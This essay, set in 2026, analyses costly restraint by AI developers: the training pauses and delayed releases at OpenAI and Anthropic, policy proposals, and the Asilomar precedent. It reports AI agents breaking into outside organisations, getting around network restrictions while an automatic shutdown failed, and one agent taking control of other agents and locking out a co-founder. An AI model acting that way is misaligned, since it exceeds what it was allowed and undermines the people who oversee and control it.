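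Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research, has argued that companies would soon have found a similar method anyway, and that researchers needed it before they could study harder problems. He may be right that the delay would have been short, but OpenAI's business benefited immediately, while it is still uncertain whether the method will help control superintelligence.

Safety research could also help careless developers get ahead. If only careful developers adopt a time-consuming new test, they slow down and lose investment to companies that ignore it. People who make this argument want more money for lobbying to make the test mandatory. The argument doesn't apply to research that makes safeguards cheaper, and it assumes that customers won't pay extra for a safer product. But it suggests that a safety discovery is worth less while its use is voluntary.

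### Stop them all, or keep the careful ones ahead?

Safety campaigners disagree about what to do about developers such as Anthropic. MIRI and others want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public supports developing it. Some campaigners also want safety researchers to treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies, and refuse to work for them.

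Their opponents answer that such pressure works best on companies that care what safety researchers think. If Anthropic lost its staff or slowed down, a developer that cares less might take the lead. The world would gain some time but might end up with a more dangerous system.

Whether stopping a careful developer reduces the risk depends on how long it delays the technology. Suppose the risk of disaster is 15 per cent if a careful developer builds the technology first and 30 per cent if a careless one does, and each year of safety research cuts a developer's remaining risk by a tenth. If stopping the careful developer causes a four-year delay, the careless one's risk falls only to about 20 per cent, so stopping has made disaster more likely. It takes a delay of about seven years to bring that risk below 15 per cent. In a close race the delay would probably be months.

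Landau-Taylor doubts that any delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so the country may handle AI less competently in 2035 than in 2025. But many people who want a delay hope to use the time for technical research, which accumulates even under a bad government. Others in the field fear that the problem is too hard to solve even with a century of research, in which case a short pause would achieve little.

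These calculations assume that only one developer stops. A ban on every company would not give the lead to a careless one, so someone can support Anthropic and want such a ban without contradiction. The two camps disagree about what to do until a ban exists, and about whether a company that is winning will still push for one.

### Biologists who stopped themselves

Researchers have sometimes agreed to pause risky work. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments of this kind, and Berg later wrote that everyone did.

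About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it paid. It relaxed them from 1979, after the danger had turned out to be much smaller than people had feared.

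At Asilomar the experts recognised a danger before anyone was harmed and gave up work they wanted to do. But the pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments and there was almost nothing to sell. The scientists were also protecting themselves, since they would have been the first to catch an infection. After the pause, the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Even so, in 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a piece of DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified, and later had to repeat the work.

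In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed a list of principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but they didn't agree to postpone any work. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Musk signed it but launched xAI the same year, whereas the biologist Paul Berg had given up his own experiment before he asked others to pause some recombinant DNA research in 1974. No leading AI developer announced a pause in response to the institute's letter.

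## What did each actor give up in 2026 when restraint was costly?

In 2026 several leading developers interrupted their own work. What they lost by doing so is better evidence of their motives than anything they wrote about it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care about safety or to want only a reputation for caution. Either kind of company would publish a warning, so a warning shouldn't change the observer's mind. But if a company that cares would accept a certain delay 80 per cent of the time, and the other kind 20 per cent, the delay should raise the observer's estimate that the company cares from 50 to 80 per cent. If the company would lose so little that the second kind would accept the delay 60 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 57 per cent. It therefore matters how much each company lost and whether anyone outside it could confirm the loss.

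### A break-in and a two-week pause

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in the site's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that the agents sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed.

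On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It slowed the model's release, as Axios reported the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the earlier break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training.

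By then OpenAI had paused training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, were still on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, not counting the time the company lost. The new monitoring is a lasting expense and needs about 20 per cent extra computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes rules that give staff who receive a serious alert 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't,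 they are expected to pause the activity.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training exercise had to find obscure information without using the internet. It got around the network restrictions, tested a connection to an outside chatbot by asking a question about France, and then sent the chatbot 18 requests for help. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the exercise by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The August rules allowed a fifth of that time for ruling out a false alarm.

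OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break the system itself. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other misbehaviour, by agents that had searched federal websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI attributed the pause to the exercise of 20 September. Either way, the company had stopped work that mattered to it, and it later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

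On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is weaker evidence of restraint than the pause, because customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have withheld it.

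OpenAI didn't hold back for long. According to thezvi's weekly survey, it had released Astra 6.2 and a companion model, Sol 6.2, by late November, so it must have resumed testing its best models before then. He also quotes a user who said an Astra 6.2 agent had taken over their company's other agents and locked a co-founder out of his main means of controlling them. The problem evidently hasn't disappeared, though one anecdote can't show whether the new model behaves better than the one OpenAI withheld.

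### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay began before the Hugging Face break-in. From February to June, it held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security weaknesses. In April it let selected organisations use the model to repair their systems, and an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an October post in which Amodei defended the company's record. In that post, he said the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

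Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. At the end of August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, these measures followed an embarrassing failure.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary.

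Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model allows a rough estimate of what that delay would cost. In the model, a year's head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 per cent. If the chance changes at a steady rate, falling six weeks behind lowers it by about 2.5 percentage points, which is an expected loss of about $25 billion on a prize of $1 trillion. The estimate is only as reliable as Gan's assumptions, but it shows why a short delay can be expensive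 even for a rich company.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Tech Trenches points out that the shares were joining a set of stock indexes at the close of trading, so index funds had to buy them regardless of the essay. The rise therefore doesn't show that the delay was good for business.

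### Google, Meta and governments

Google and Meta also had incidents, but there is less evidence that they showed restraint. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it restricted access at first, though companies also do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta's Muse broke into another company during a test, which Meta blamed on a configuration error. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the wider industry needn't slow down.

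No government is known to have given up an AI capability of its own in 2026 because it was dangerous. The nearest case came in June, when the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then shut down access to both. Masnick, who writes about technology policy, reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had told the government that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The government showed it could stop a frontier model within days of its release, but it was Anthropic that lost sales.

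| Actor | When in 2026 | What it gave up | Cost | Trigger | Who could verify it | When it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | February | The Pentagon's contract terms | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and other federal business | A demand to allow all lawful uses | Two federal courts | The Pentagon's designation is still in force |
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | The model's skill at finding security weaknesses | Anyone could see the June release, but only Anthropic knew when the model was ready | June, with a safer version |
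| OpenAI | July and August | Training of its latest models | "Great cost", with no figure | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber skills | Only OpenAI | After two weeks, but 28 August for the large run |
| Anthropic | August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | No figure | Followed Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Only Anthropic | After several weeks |
| Meta | By September | A Muse model's planned launch date | No figure | Safety and security concerns | Only Meta | Not known |
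| OpenAI | September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A competitive disadvantage, with no figure | An agent that got around network restrictions | Only OpenAI | Date not known, but before the November releases |
| OpenAI | September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | At most two months without a new flagship | Unauthorised behaviour | Anyone could see that it wasn't released, but only OpenAI knew why | November, with Astra 6.2 |
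| Anthropic | November | The planned start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident | Only Anthropic | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Any government | 2026 | No case found | | | | |

The public has the best evidence about Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because the dispute went to court and both sides had to produce documents. For most of the other cases, the public has only the company's own account.

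### What the companies promised alone

On 12 September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

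The essay committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, letting independent evaluators work inside the company. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and Anthropic couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. For a slowdown, Amodei looked first to an agreement among companies in democratic countries, which would need an exemption from American competition law, and then to negotiations with China. The possible agreements with China ranged from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

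Other developers welcomed the essay. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but this didn't commit him to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. The governments were hostile. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and President Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

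thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. METR worked inside Anthropic until late October and reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

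In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei moved from proposing agreements between companies to proposing a federal law. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. A government agency could block the training or release of a model that crossed certain thresholds and lacked adequate safeguards. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposed the wait because he fears a loop in which AI builds ever better versions of itself without human guidance.

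Anthropic is trying a weaker version of the waiting period on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't said anyone will check. The longer wait in Amodei's proposed law would also need inspectors. As The New Indian Express points out, the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, and a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering ordinary questions.

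On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. The piece proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

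OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text but not whether it obeys. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. At one in two, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own progress on this measure and has begun to do so. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

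Publishing those figures is the only definite new step OpenAI promised to take alone. Its statement included no numerical limit, deadline or enforcement body, so nobody could say when the company had broken its word about superintelligence. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as wanting common rules so that more careful companies are not put "at a competitive disadvantage".

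### Why did they hold back?

Companies that are sincerely worried should sometimes hold back before anything goes wrong, even when customers wouldn't notice the danger. Anthropic's handling of Mythos and its November delay fit this description best. OpenAI's slowing of Astra's release fits in part, because the company acted on a test result, but it did so three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in made headlines. The length of the delays fits less well. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago, losing six weeks out of 52 still leaves it with about 1.8 times the earlier year's progress. The company also launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. Amodei can reply that he calls only for the industry to slow down and considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But his actions so far have slowed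 Anthropic much less than the danger he describes seems to require.

Fear of lawsuits and regulation would lead a company to react mainly to incidents that had become public, or were about to. It would offer enough to make a strict law look unnecessary and ask for protection from the courts and state legislatures. OpenAI's pauses fit the first part of this description. Members of Congress had responded to the break-in with proposals such as an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a voluntary slowdown could help put off such laws.

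Anthropic's public position doesn't match the draft bill it had been promoting to Congress. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. But the draft, which leaked in October, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Two days after the first press report, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the company may have been asking for less in private than he asked for in public.

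Critics often accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that restrict its competitors. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called its approach "a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture" in 2025. The economist George Stigler argued decades earlier that industries usually shape regulation for their own benefit. If Anthropic were doing this, its proposals should burden others more than itself. Tighter limits on chip exports would, because they fall on Chinese developers. A waiting period would slow every frontier developer equally, which suits whichever company is already ahead. A company that has just raised $81 billion can also afford inspections more easily than a challenger can. But the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so smaller ones would be exempt until they caught up.

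Alex Tabarrok, also an economist, doubts that this is capture, because companies usually shape regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. The leaked draft weakens his point, since Anthropic was promoting it privately. But the draft would have eased the rules for every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals, so it looks more like an attempt to avoid strict laws than to hold back competitors. A developer that really feared AI would also want to bind its rivals, so wanting common rules doesn't reveal a company's motive.

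The delays might also have happened anyway. EconoTimes says developers might welcome a rest because good training data is getting harder to find, data centres take a long time to build and the companies need to recover what they have spent. If these problems explained the pauses, progress should have been slowing down, but METR found the opposite at Anthropic. Shortages are also a poor explanation for OpenAI's pauses, since they began straight after specific failures and the company ended the August pause on its largest run once new security measures were in place.

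The November delay is harder to judge, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company's prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there could have led to legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic postponed something. But the prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, and five weeks later Amodei presented it as an example of leadership. Tech Trenches suspects a pattern, since Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to a product launch or a share sale. That is weak evidence by itself, because there were so many launches that year that almost any essay would have appeared close to one.

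OpenAI may have paused both because its agents frightened its own researchers and because it expected Congress to act, and either reason might have been enough. The two motives would lead to different decisions if a company found a serious danger that was expensive to fix and unknown outside the company. An evaluator with a copy of the training schedule from before the discovery could check whether the company had changed it.
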